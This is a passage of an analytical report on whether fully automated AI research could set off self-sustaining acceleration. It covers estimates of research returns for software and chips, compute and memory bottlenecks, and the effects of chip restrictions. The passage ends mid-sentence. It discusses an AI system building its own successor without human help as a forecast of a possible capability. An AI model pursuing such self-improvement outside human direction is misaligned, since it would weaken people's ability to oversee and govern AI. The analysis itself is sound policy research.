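No fully automated loop exists to observe yet, because people still do part of the research in every field involved. Researchers therefore estimate the return to research, *r*, from the history of human research, and assume that new ideas would get harder to find at the same rate for AI researchers. For software, the estimates are close to the threshold of 1, with wide margins of error. A separate calculation puts the strength of today's partly automated software loop below the threshold.

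### Returns to software research

To estimate *r* (doublings of efficiency per doubling of research effort), researchers often measure effort by the number of people who publish in a field, and results by the computing power its best programs need to reach a given level of performance.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates returns for five kinds of software. Two are not AI in today's sense: SAT solvers, which work out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, and linear programming, which finds the best plan within fixed limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. Where the table gives both a central estimate and an interval, the central estimate is the one Forethought quotes.

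| Field | Central estimate of *r* | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | – |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | – | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

Only for SAT solvers does the interval for the return lie entirely above 1. The best data, from the chess program Stockfish, gave a return of 0.825, which is too low for acceleration. Erdil and colleagues also found that a popular shortcut, dividing growth in efficiency by growth in effort, probably overestimates the return for chess by a large margin.

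Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that the simple model overstates the case for runaway progress if some of a field's gains came from software advances in other fields.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives newer estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central values range from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90 per cent intervals include 1, and the third starts at 1.07. Ho and Whitfill consider their measures of both effort and results very imperfect, and want experiments instead of more historical data.

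### How 1.4 becomes 1.2

The most widely used single figure for software is 1.2, from Davidson and Houlden in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They started from the estimate for computer vision and adjusted it five times:

| Adjustment | Reason | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| × 2 | Efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
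| × 1.45 | Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| × 0.75 | Experimental compute would stop growing | 3 |
| × 9/16 | Researchers could no longer pick easy ideas at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| − 0.5 | Returns will have diminished further by 2030 | 1.2 |

The fraction 9/16 is the ratio of two measured doubling times for efficiency in image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every nine months. OpenAI kept the level of capability fixed and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months. Keeping capability fixed partly removes the effect of growing hardware. For the last adjustment, Davidson and Houlden assumed that software can still become about ten billion times as efficient, and that *r* falls steadily to zero as it does.

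Most of the adjustments are judgements, and the result is sensitive to them. Small machine-learning experiments suggested a factor of about 1.7 for the first adjustment, while studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. If the other steps stayed the same, a factor of 1.7 would give a final return of 1.0, and 2.5 would give 1.5. Davidson and Houlden allow for this with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and the distribution they chose puts about 58 per cent of the probability above 1.

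A return of 1.2 also implies only mild acceleration. Under their median assumptions, each doubling of software quality would take about 3 per cent less time than the last. After ten doublings, progress would be about 1.4 times as fast, even if *r* never fell. They expect a much larger speed-up at the start, when AI takes over the research. Their median guess is a factor of eight, with a range from two to 32. Even a loop that fell just short of the threshold could therefore bring several years of normal software progress within one year, before it began to slow.

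### Chips get better while research gets harder

The historical return for chips is much higher. According to Davidson and colleagues, each doubling of research inputs produced roughly five doublings of computation per dollar. Yet the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that hardware research needs more and more effort to maintain the same rate of progress.

Both findings can be true. Suppose computation per dollar doubles every two years, and research effort doubles every ten. Each doubling of effort then comes with five doublings of computation per dollar, so *r* is 5. But after 40 years, the same two-year doubling takes 16 times as many researchers as at the start. Bloom and colleagues measured progress per researcher, which halves every decade in this example. Acceleration depends on whether results grow faster than effort, which they do here.

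The past figure may still be too high for research done by AI. It counts all research spending, including equipment, but AI would directly increase only the thinking. Forethought assumes that thinking makes up 60 per cent of the inputs, which reduces the return to about 3. It then doubles this to 6, because better chips also allow developers to train more capable models, and cuts it to 4, because the easiest ideas have already been found. Forethought lowers its estimate again because some experts believe today's chip technology is approaching fundamental limits, but it gives no new number, concluding only that the return is "comfortably above 1".

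The reduction from 5 to 3 is the weakest step because it assumes that AI can keep adding useful thinking while test equipment and trial production stay the same. If each new manufacturing process needs a minimum number of trial wafers, however good the theory is, the return to thinking alone could be much lower than 3.

Chip production has no comparable history, because robots have never built a chip industry. Forethought argues that twice as many robots could build twice as many new ones, which is a return of 1, and that any improvement in the robots would raise the return further. Scarce raw materials could lower it, though in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity.

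### Forethought's odds

In the research note that contains these estimates, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill also judge how likely each loop is to sustain acceleration once AI does all its work:

| Loop | Probability of sustained acceleration |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 50% |
| Chip technology alone | 65% |
| Chip production alone | 80% |
| Software and chip technology together | 75% |
| All three together | 90% |

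These numbers are judgements, not the output of a statistical model. They come from what Forethought calls a rough note, and they don't account for regulation, conflict or anything else people might do to slow AI down.

The loops' chances are linked because all three would be weaker if extra intelligence turned out to help little with research. This is why Forethought gives the software and chip technology loops a combined chance of only 75 per cent. If the two were independent, the chance that at least one could accelerate on its own would be about 83 per cent.

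Even by these fairly optimistic judgements, there is only about a 50% chance that the software loop could accelerate on existing chips alone. The judgements also assume full automation, which hasn't arrived.

### Fifteen per cent against nine

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure how strong the software loop is now. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for a model's capability, which combines many benchmarks. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

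return to research × gain in research productivity per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. For the last quantity they looked at how ECI scores rise with training compute. Each time compute grows by a factor of about 2.72 (the mathematical constant *e*), the score rises by about 6.5 points. They assume that better algorithms help as much as more compute does. The gain in productivity per point, *x*, must then satisfy:

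1 × *x* × 6.5 > 1, so *x* > 0.154

AI research therefore has to become about 15 per cent more productive with each additional ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research that much more productive.

One doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With a return of 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research effort. If each point raises research effort by 15.4 per cent, effort also doubles over those 4.5 points, so the next doubling takes as long as the last. If each point raises effort by more than that, the next doubling takes less time.

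The best available figure for the actual gain comes from a survey in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document Anthropic published about the model's abilities and risks. Its engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding tool Claude Code, studies had found no clear benefit. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gives:

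ln 4 ÷ 16 = 1.386 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.087, or about 9 per cent per point

For the loop to reach the threshold over the same 16 points, productivity would have had to rise by a factor of e^(16 ÷ 6.5), or about 12. (This assumes the 15 per cent compounds continuously. Compounding it once per point gives a factor of 9.4.) Taken at face value, the fourfold gain means the loop has a little over half the strength it needs.

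Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also covers only the tasks people do themselves, and research needs experiments as well. By one estimate, researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. If people's work counts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in that work raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or 3 per cent per ECI point.

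### How easily the result changes

Two of the researchers describe the calibration, in a note for METR, as "very loose and meant to be a first draft". Changing one input at a time shows how loose it is:

| Assumption | Needed per ECI point | Achieved per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 15% | 9% |
| Uplift is twofold, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers | 15% | 4% |
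| People's work is a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |
| Return to research is 0.825, as in computer chess | 19% | 9% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points | 15% | 17% |

The last two rows reverse the result. The tenfold figure is a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI for growth in all the methods that go into a model, while the threefold figure is from 2024 and covers only the main phase of training. The final row is an extreme case, but the points probably haven't all added equal gains. Coding agents were of little measurable use in early 2025 and have improved a great deal since, so the most recent points have probably added more than average.

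Other inputs are weak too. The estimate of research effort uses laboratories' total staff, including people who do no research. It also relies on guesses about how laboratories divide their spending among people, experiments and the inference that runs AI researchers, because no laboratory publishes this. Dividing efficiency growth by effort growth works only while progress is steady, and the same shortcut overestimated returns in chess. The survey and the 16 points also refer to different models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8.

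On the published data, the software loop probably isn't sustaining its own acceleration yet, but a plausible change to one or two of the calculation's inputs would imply that it is.

### AI's share of the work

The laboratories' own figures have risen much faster than any estimate of the loop's strength:

| Measure | Change | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: share of approved code written by AI | Low single digits to over 80% | January 2025 to May 2026 |
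| Anthropic's R&D Automation Index: share of research work AI does with only high-level supervision | 1% to 26% | March to August 2026 |
| Anthropic: lines of code merged per engineer per day | About eightfold | 2024 to second quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI: share of research compute used for internal coding inference | 100-fold | Six months to July 2026 |

None of these measures shows how much faster research is going. By Amdahl's law, if writing code takes 40 per cent of a researcher's time, AI that did all of it instantly would make the researcher only 1.7 times as fast. More lines of code don't necessarily mean more discoveries either.

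The 100-fold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute used for coding inference started from a low base. A share can't exceed 100 per cent, so it was at most 1 per cent six months earlier, and the rise can't be repeated. The rise does show that OpenAI considers its coding agents worth running instead of other experiments. But it measures an input to research, and if the extra inference counts as research effort, the return to research looks lower.

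Anthropic's comparison of research decisions is more relevant to the strength of the loops, because choosing the next step is one of the skills in which people might have kept an advantage over AI longest. In April 2026, Mythos Preview chose better than human researchers in 64 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025.

Other results show that AI models' abilities still have large gaps. The models tend to beat people given eight to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but they often fail at complex debugging. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra still can't do some of the company's research debugging tasks, which take experienced researchers hours or days. In METR's test with the NanoGPT speedrun, agents working alone contributed little.

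There is hardly any sign yet of a strong economic loop outside the laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors still fund most of the companies' spending.

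### The case that the threshold is near

The fullest argument for a strong software loop is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). It has more than 20 authors, including the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

One estimate of the workforce AI could provide starts from OpenAI's capacity to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens for work that would take a person a day. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output is equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading laboratories employ thousands. The estimate applies only if AI becomes as good as expert researchers and costs no more to run than today's models.

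To calculate how fast progress could accelerate, Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. In the equation from the previous section, λ measures how much extra researchers help and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 24 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast within about 17 months, and a year of progress at today's rate would then take five weeks.

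This timetable depends on an unusually high value of λ, 1.40, at which twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress a year. Standard models keep λ at or below 1. Under Davidson and Houlden's assumptions, each doubling takes only 3 per cent less time than the last, so a tenfold acceleration would need about 66 doublings, twice as many as they think software has left. The 17 months are best read as conditional on the favourable estimates holding and nothing else getting in the way, as Chan and colleagues state.

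But their argument doesn't depend on the exact timetable. AI's contribution to research is growing quickly, and the tasks it can complete have lengthened from seconds in 2023 to hours or days. Historical estimates of *r* mostly leave out improvements made after the main training run, so the true return could be higher. More capable AI may also contribute more than additional researchers would, since many mediocre scientists may never match one brilliant one. Chan and colleagues accept that productivity gains have not reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

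They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this last point, so the two papers' agreement that the threshold lies ahead is not independent confirmation. The field is small, and much of its evidence comes from the same few datasets.

### The case that it is further off

Sceptics can use much of the same evidence. The historical returns all come from years when computing power grew very fast, and some of the best ideas, such as the transformer, bring large gains only in big training runs. If part of the apparent progress in software was really progress in chips, *r* would be lower on a fixed stock of chips, perhaps well below 1. This is the most damaging objection to the idea that software could accelerate alone, because it would then have to do so on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson and Houlden try to correct for this in their fourth adjustment, but they base the correction on a single comparison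 from image recognition.

Even a real acceleration could be temporary, ending when AI runs out of easily tested improvements. And progress so far doesn't look like a loop that is speeding up. AI went from writing almost none of Anthropic's code to writing most of it, yet Chan and colleagues themselves describe the progress of the last few years as rapid but "largely steady". This evidence isn't conclusive, because outsiders know little about the training compute of models released since 2024 and so can't separate the effects of better algorithms from those of larger training runs. Much of the rise in AI's share of the work is also very recent, and its effects would show up only in later models.

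Forecasts differ as widely as the estimates. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave 8 per cent. Clark said in May 2026 that there was a 60 per cent chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system would exist that could build its own successor without human help. These forecasts are compatible because such a system could exist without tripling the pace of progress.

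### What to measure

The laboratories already hold much of the missing data. The most useful data would show how each laboratory divides its research spending among staff, experiments and inference, and how quickly each part grows. For example, if research effort now grows tenfold a year while efficiency only triples, the return to research is about 0.5, and the threshold rises from 15 to 32 per cent per ECI point.

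A randomised trial could measure the productivity gain directly. A laboratory would give some teams its newest model and others an older one, then compare how much each team improved a training method. A difference of one ECI point is probably too small to detect, but models five points apart would work better. With that gap, the newer model should make research about 2.2 times as productive if the gain per point is at the threshold, and about 1.5 times if it is 9 per cent. The trial would have to measure finished research because engineers' own estimates are unreliable.

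Cunningham and colleagues also suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute to find out how far one can replace the other, though they acknowledge this would be expensive. A cheaper version is to ask research managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would add little, the supply of chips would be the main limit on what a large AI workforce could achieve.

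A government considering limits on chips would learn most from the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency at several fixed sizes of training run. Faster gains at every size would suggest that the software loop is getting stronger by itself. If the gains appeared only in the largest new runs, the loop would still depend on a growing supply of chips.

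## What physical and economic limits slow the loops?

A feedback loop with high returns can still be slow if one of its steps takes a long time or needs something in short supply. The software loop has to wait for training runs and needs chips for its experiments. The chip loops also have to wait for factories, and they compete for memory, electricity and money.

### From a chip design to a better model

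Training a leading model takes about three months, according to Davidson and colleagues, and some runs take longer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 for 90 to 165 days in 2024. Developers can avoid part of this delay by improving a finished model with further training, which is much quicker. If better algorithms double training efficiency, a 90-day run takes 45 days on the same chips and produces an equally capable model. But the loop depends on each model being better than the last, so developers will want to use some of the gain for capability instead of speed.

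Chip manufacturing slows the loops. An existing fab can start making a new design within weeks, but producing as many AI chips as the world already has takes about a year. A single training run needs only part of that stock, so its chips could be ready sooner. New factories take years to build. A $13 billion memory plant that SK Hynix is building will not open until 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*.

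OpenAI's Jalapeño took about a year from concept to tape-out, including nine months of detailed work, and OpenAI planned to start using it about a year later. Suppose a developer designs a training chip on the same schedule, then needs six months to make enough chips for a large run and three months to train a model. The table compares this with a slower and a faster design stage:

| Stage | Two-year design (months) | Nine-month design (months) | One-month design (months) |
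|---|---|---|---|
| Concept and specification | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Detailed design, up to tape-out | 24 | 9 | 1 |
| Making, testing and installing the first chips | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Making enough chips for a large training run | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Training the model | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **48** | **33** | **25** |

Cutting the design stage from two years to nine months shortens the whole process by 31 per cent. Cutting it further, to one month, makes design nine times as fast but shortens the new total by only 24 per cent. Even if design took no time, a new chip would still take two years to affect a training run.

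A company can start on its next chip before the last one is in use, so it can release new chips more often than every two years. But a model trained on the new chip can't help design another chip until its training is finished. At 25 months per trip, the chip technology loop could complete fewer than five trips in ten years, while a software loop at three months per trip could complete 40. To speed up the chip loop much more, AI would have to shorten the later stages as well, for example by finding more faults before a chip goes to the fab.

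### Do more researchers need more chips?

The software loop doesn't have to wait for factories, but its researchers still have to test their ideas on chips. Better algorithms let a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips, but they don't add computing power for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this constraint one of the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

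How much this matters depends on how easily researchers can replace experimental compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use σ per cent more compute per researcher. The table shows how much total research effort grows when a laboratory adds researchers but no chips, assuming that labour and compute have equal weight at the start:

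| σ | Research effort with 10 times the researchers | With 1,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 |

At 0.5, even an infinite number of researchers could only double the research effort. At 1 or above, there is no such ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for acceleration. If σ is above 1, acceleration requires the usual condition, a return to research greater than 1. If σ is exactly 1 and compute has half the weight, the return must be greater than 2. If σ is below 1, the software loop can produce explosive growth only if progress makes further improvements easier to find. If it did, a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without any AI, which they find fairly implausible.

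Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 for the software return already includes a reduction of a quarter because experimental compute would stop growing. A reduction of half instead would have put the estimate below the threshold of 1.

### One dataset, two answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of four laboratories (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. They collected 27 yearly observations of staff numbers, wages, the price of renting chips and the compute used for research. If laboratories use much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, compute and staff are probably good substitutes.

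This gave a σ of 2.58, which suggests that compute would not be a serious bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu then repeated the analysis, replacing raw compute with the number of experiments a laboratory could run at close to the size of the largest models. This time σ was −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments grows too.

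The two answers differ because the largest models grew faster than compute became cheaper. If the price of compute falls to a tenth and the largest training run becomes 1,000 times as big, a fixed amount of compute costs a tenth as much, but a full-size experiment costs 100 times as much. In the first analysis, laboratories bought far more compute once it became cheap, as they would if it could replace staff. In the second, they kept paying for experiments that had become very expensive, as they would if staff could not replace them.

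The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second analysis, this assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, so the analysis could not have detected a laboratory replacing some of its experiments with more staff. The first result also depends on how compute prices are calculated. With a different method, σ fell to 0.89, slightly below 1.

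### Better or smaller experiments

AI systems doing research might need fewer experiments than human researchers do. They could reject weak ideas before testing them, design one experiment to answer several questions, or test ideas on small models and extrapolate the results to large ones. If tests that use a thousandth of the compute of a full-size experiment are reliable, a laboratory can run 1,000 of them in its place.

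Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't remove the bottleneck, because the number of tests is still limited. AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. Chan and colleagues think this is plausible, since some extrapolations from very small models already work, but they warn that researchers may learn little about much larger models from small tests. They consider the question unsettled.

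Laboratories use a lot of compute for exploration. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, as well as $1.8 billion on inference. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models. The totals come from press reports on documents OpenAI had shown to investors. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final run from the number of chips, the length of the run and the hourly price per chip. For example, running 60,000 H100s for 120 days at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $350 million.

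The other 90 per cent paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models that OpenAI never released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies. Final runs took 23 per cent of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai.

These figures suggest that experiments matter, but they also show how much compute AI could save by choosing them better. If OpenAI had needed only half of its exploratory compute, it would have freed 45 per cent of its research and development compute budget. Companies behind the frontier provide a rough test of whether knowledge can replace experiments. They can learn from the leaders which ideas work, so they would be expected to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax did, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, and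 Denain and Wu don't draw a firm conclusion from three companies.

The bottleneck may soon matter more. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Laboratories can therefore add AI researchers faster than they can add experiments. If σ is below 1, each additional agent will help less than the last.

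### Algorithms that need large training runs

A shortage of chips could also reduce the benefit of ideas that researchers have already found. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats training compute as a possible bottleneck separate from experimental compute. Training compute would limit progress if new algorithms brought large gains only in large training runs.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that training language models had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed the improvements in a small modern transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements were worth less than a factor of two. With all of them, the small transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the main type of language model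 before the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so some of the improvements overlapped.

The researchers then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. The transformers were about eight times as efficient as the LSTMs at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. By extrapolation, they estimated that switching to transformers improved efficiency 352-fold for a large training run in 2023. A better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more in large runs, contributed another factor of 3.7, and all the other improvements they counted contributed a factor of only 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold. For very small runs the total was only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's Law would bring in ten years.

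The large figures are uncertain because the biggest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and small errors grow when researchers extrapolate far beyond that size. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out newer methods, such as training models to reason at length before answering.

These results support the sceptics' view that part of the apparent progress in software came from growing compute. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, developers train larger and larger mixture-of-experts models. Each is twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer of the same size, so the algorithm never improves. But compared with an LSTM, efficiency appears to grow by 63 per cent a year, just because the training runs are getting bigger.

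Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme model to show what this could mean for the software loop. Let *C* be capability, *A* algorithmic efficiency and *T* training compute:

C = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) is whichever of the two is smaller, so better algorithms stop helping once *A* reaches *T*. The table compares this with the usual assumption that capability depends on effective compute, A × T:

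| Training compute (*T*) | Algorithmic efficiency (*A*) | Capability, usual model | Capability, extreme model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 200 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 200,000 | 40,000 |

With *T* fixed at 100, capability stops at 10,000 however good the algorithms become. When compute doubles in the last row, capability quadruples, because the laboratory can finally use some of the algorithms it had already found.

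In practice, progress is unlikely to stop so abruptly. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might look for algorithms that suit small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The 33-fold speed-up in the NanoGPT speedrun shows that large gains are possible on fixed chips, though part of the speed-up came from faster code and from methods developed elsewhere.

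A laboratory short of chips might also overlook good ideas if it tests them only on small models. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an algorithm that greatly improves a large model can have little effect on a small one, or even make it worse.

### Which shortages could end soon?

The supply of AI chips is still growing quickly, so shortages are slowing the growth without stopping it. Some could ease much sooner than others. The times in this table are rough judgements:

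| Shortage | Faster relief | Slower relief |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | Convert ordinary memory production (months to a year) | Build new memory fabs (several years) |
| Advanced packaging | Add lines at existing sites (about a year) | Build new plants (one to three years) |
| Lithography and processor wafers | Take capacity from phones and other products (months to a year) | Build fabs and the machines for them (several years) |
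| Electricity | Use chips that do more work per watt (with each generation) | Build power plants and grid connections (several years) |
| Capital | Raise money from investors (weeks to months) | Earn it from AI customers (years) |

**Memory** appears to be the tightest limit now. SK Hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is about twice the supply, according to CNews's *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет*. Samsung has already allocated its entire 2027 output of HBM4, the newest generation.

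SK Hynix also says it has sold all its memory production through 2029. But 聯合新聞網's *SK海力士：記憶體缺到2030年 已與14家主要客戶簽長約* reports that the company's long-term agreements, with 14 major customers, cover only a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, so some of the production it calls sold may not be under long-term contract.

Samsung is raising its capital spending by 62 per cent to $63 billion this year, according to Dir.bg's *Самsung предупреди за още по-тежък недостиг на памети през 2027 г*, but more money won't end the memory shortage quickly. The next generations of HBM need larger chips with more metal layers, which take up more factory capacity. Converting production lines for ordinary memory helps AI companies but leaves less memory for other buyers. Samsung expects worldwide smartphone shipments to fall by more than 10 per cent in 2026.

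Packaging was the first major bottleneck, from late 2024 to early 2025, according to Epoch AI. Two industry newsletters disagree about how scarce packaging still is. *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* describes packaging as easing and HBM as the new constraint, while *The AI Hardware Primer* reports that customers have booked all of TSMC's packaging capacity through 2027. Both could be right if TSMC is expanding quickly and customers reserve the new capacity in advance. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65 per cent in one quarter, to roughly 800,000 chips, which suggests that at least some customers can get much more packaging.

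**Lithography** has left more room for growth. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 per cent of the world's HBM and of TSMC's main type of advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of advanced processor production, according to Epoch AI. AI companies can therefore outbid phone and computer makers for wafers without waiting for new lithography machines. But if AI's use of wafers grew by 70 per cent a year, as fast as hyperscalers' capital spending has, it would equal all of 2025's advanced production by 2029. Further growth would then depend on new fabs and more lithography machines from ASML.

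**Electricity** limits how many finished chips a company can use. A million chips rated at 1,400 watts, like Nvidia's GB300, need 1.4 gigawatts before cooling, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. More efficient chips help, but developers have so far used the savings to run more of them. Local opposition can also delay data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth over three years. That is small compared with the more than $700 billion the four largest hyperscalers expect to spend in 2026 alone.

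**Capital** can arrive and disappear the fastest. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI finds that its compute spending is growing fourfold a year. If that growth continued for two more years, Anthropic alone would be spending about $640 billion a year, nearly as much as those four hyperscalers together in 2026. Spending can't outgrow the economy for long unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

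Doubts about future demand can limit supply even while chips are scarce. In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, Howell (2026) notes the risk that the present shortage will lead to overcapacity. A memory company that starts a fab today has to guess how many chips AI developers will buy around 2030, so it has good reason to ask for five-year contracts before building.

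## What would restricting chips do to each loop?

Restricting chips affects the software loop indirectly, by limiting the computing power that AI systems doing research run on and use to test ideas. Suppose governments could stop chips from improving or growing in number anywhere in the world, without smuggling or legal obstacles. Software could still improve, and whether its progress could keep accelerating on its own would depend mainly on the return to software research.

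### Three possible worlds

When AI does all the research, progress accelerates if the returns to software and chip research add up to more than 1 (r_S + r_H > 1). Freezing chips removes r_H, so progress then accelerates only if r_S exceeds 1 by itself.

If the software loop can keep accelerating on its own, freezing chips slows progress but doesn't stop the acceleration. For example, if returns are 1.2 for software and 0.6 for chips, and the first doubling of cumulative research takes a year, AI research labour grows twelvefold in about 19 months with both loops running and about 32 months with chips frozen. The real difference would be smaller at first, because a new chip takes about two years to affect a trained model, even with a one-month design stage. Chips that AI designed during those 19 months would arrive too late to contribute to that growth.

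The freeze would have a larger effect on the level of AI capability. If computing capacity would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year, laboratories would have about a sixth as much after two years, and could run only a sixth as many AI researchers. The freeze would also lower the ceiling on capability. Davidson and colleagues estimate that better software could raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude (a factor of ten trillion) before reaching physical limits. Chip technology could add another six, and chip production another five, not counting solar power from space. In recent years, three orders of magnitude have brought a jump in capability like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so software alone would produce about four more such jumps.

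If acceleration needs both loops, freezing chip improvement can stop it. With returns of 0.6 each, twelvefold growth takes 32 months when chips keep improving and more than 13 years when they don't. A partial restriction might not be enough. To stop acceleration, it would have to bring the sum of the two returns from 1.2 to below 1, which means cutting the chip return from 0.6 to below 0.4, a reduction of more than a third. If the software return were 0.9, it would have to cut the chip return by more than five-sixths.

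If the two returns add up to less than 1, the loops can't sustain acceleration on their own, so a restriction would only slow growth driven from outside them, such as by rising spending on chips. In the earlier example, where the returns are 0.3 and 0.4 and spending on chips rises by 10 per cent a year, AI research labour grows by about 33 per cent a year. If chips stopped improving but companies could still buy more of them, that would fall to about 14 per cent (10 ÷ (1 − 0.3)). If companies couldn't buy more either, growth would fade towards zero.

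Forethought roughly estimates a 50 per cent chance that progress would accelerate with the software loop alone, and a 75 per cent chance with the chip technology loop as well. If those estimates are right, a chip freeze would cause progress to fade instead of accelerating in about 25 per cent of cases, or 40 per cent if the chip production loop is also counted.

The software return will fall as ideas run out, so a chip freeze that couldn't prevent software progress from accelerating might still end the acceleration earlier. Davidson and colleagues add that new chips allow new software improvements, which a freeze would also prevent.

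### If research needs more experiments

So far, AI researchers have been able to compensate at least partly for a lack of experimental compute. If they can no longer do so, a chip limit also stops the software loop from accelerating, because a laboratory with a fixed number of chips can only run the same number of full-size experiments each year. Research then accumulates at a constant rate, so if one doubling of cumulative research takes a year, the next takes two years and the one after that takes four. This holds even with a software return of 1.2, which would otherwise be enough for acceleration.

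Better algorithms would not remove this bottleneck by themselves. According to Chan and colleagues, such algorithms make research and training more efficient by the same proportion, so a laboratory that uses the gain to train a more capable model also needs more demanding experiments. Whether research works this way is unknown, because Whitfill and Wu's two analyses gave opposite answers.

### Why chips are easier to control than algorithms

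The standard case for compute governance comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that chips have four properties that make them easier to govern than data, algorithms or skilled people:

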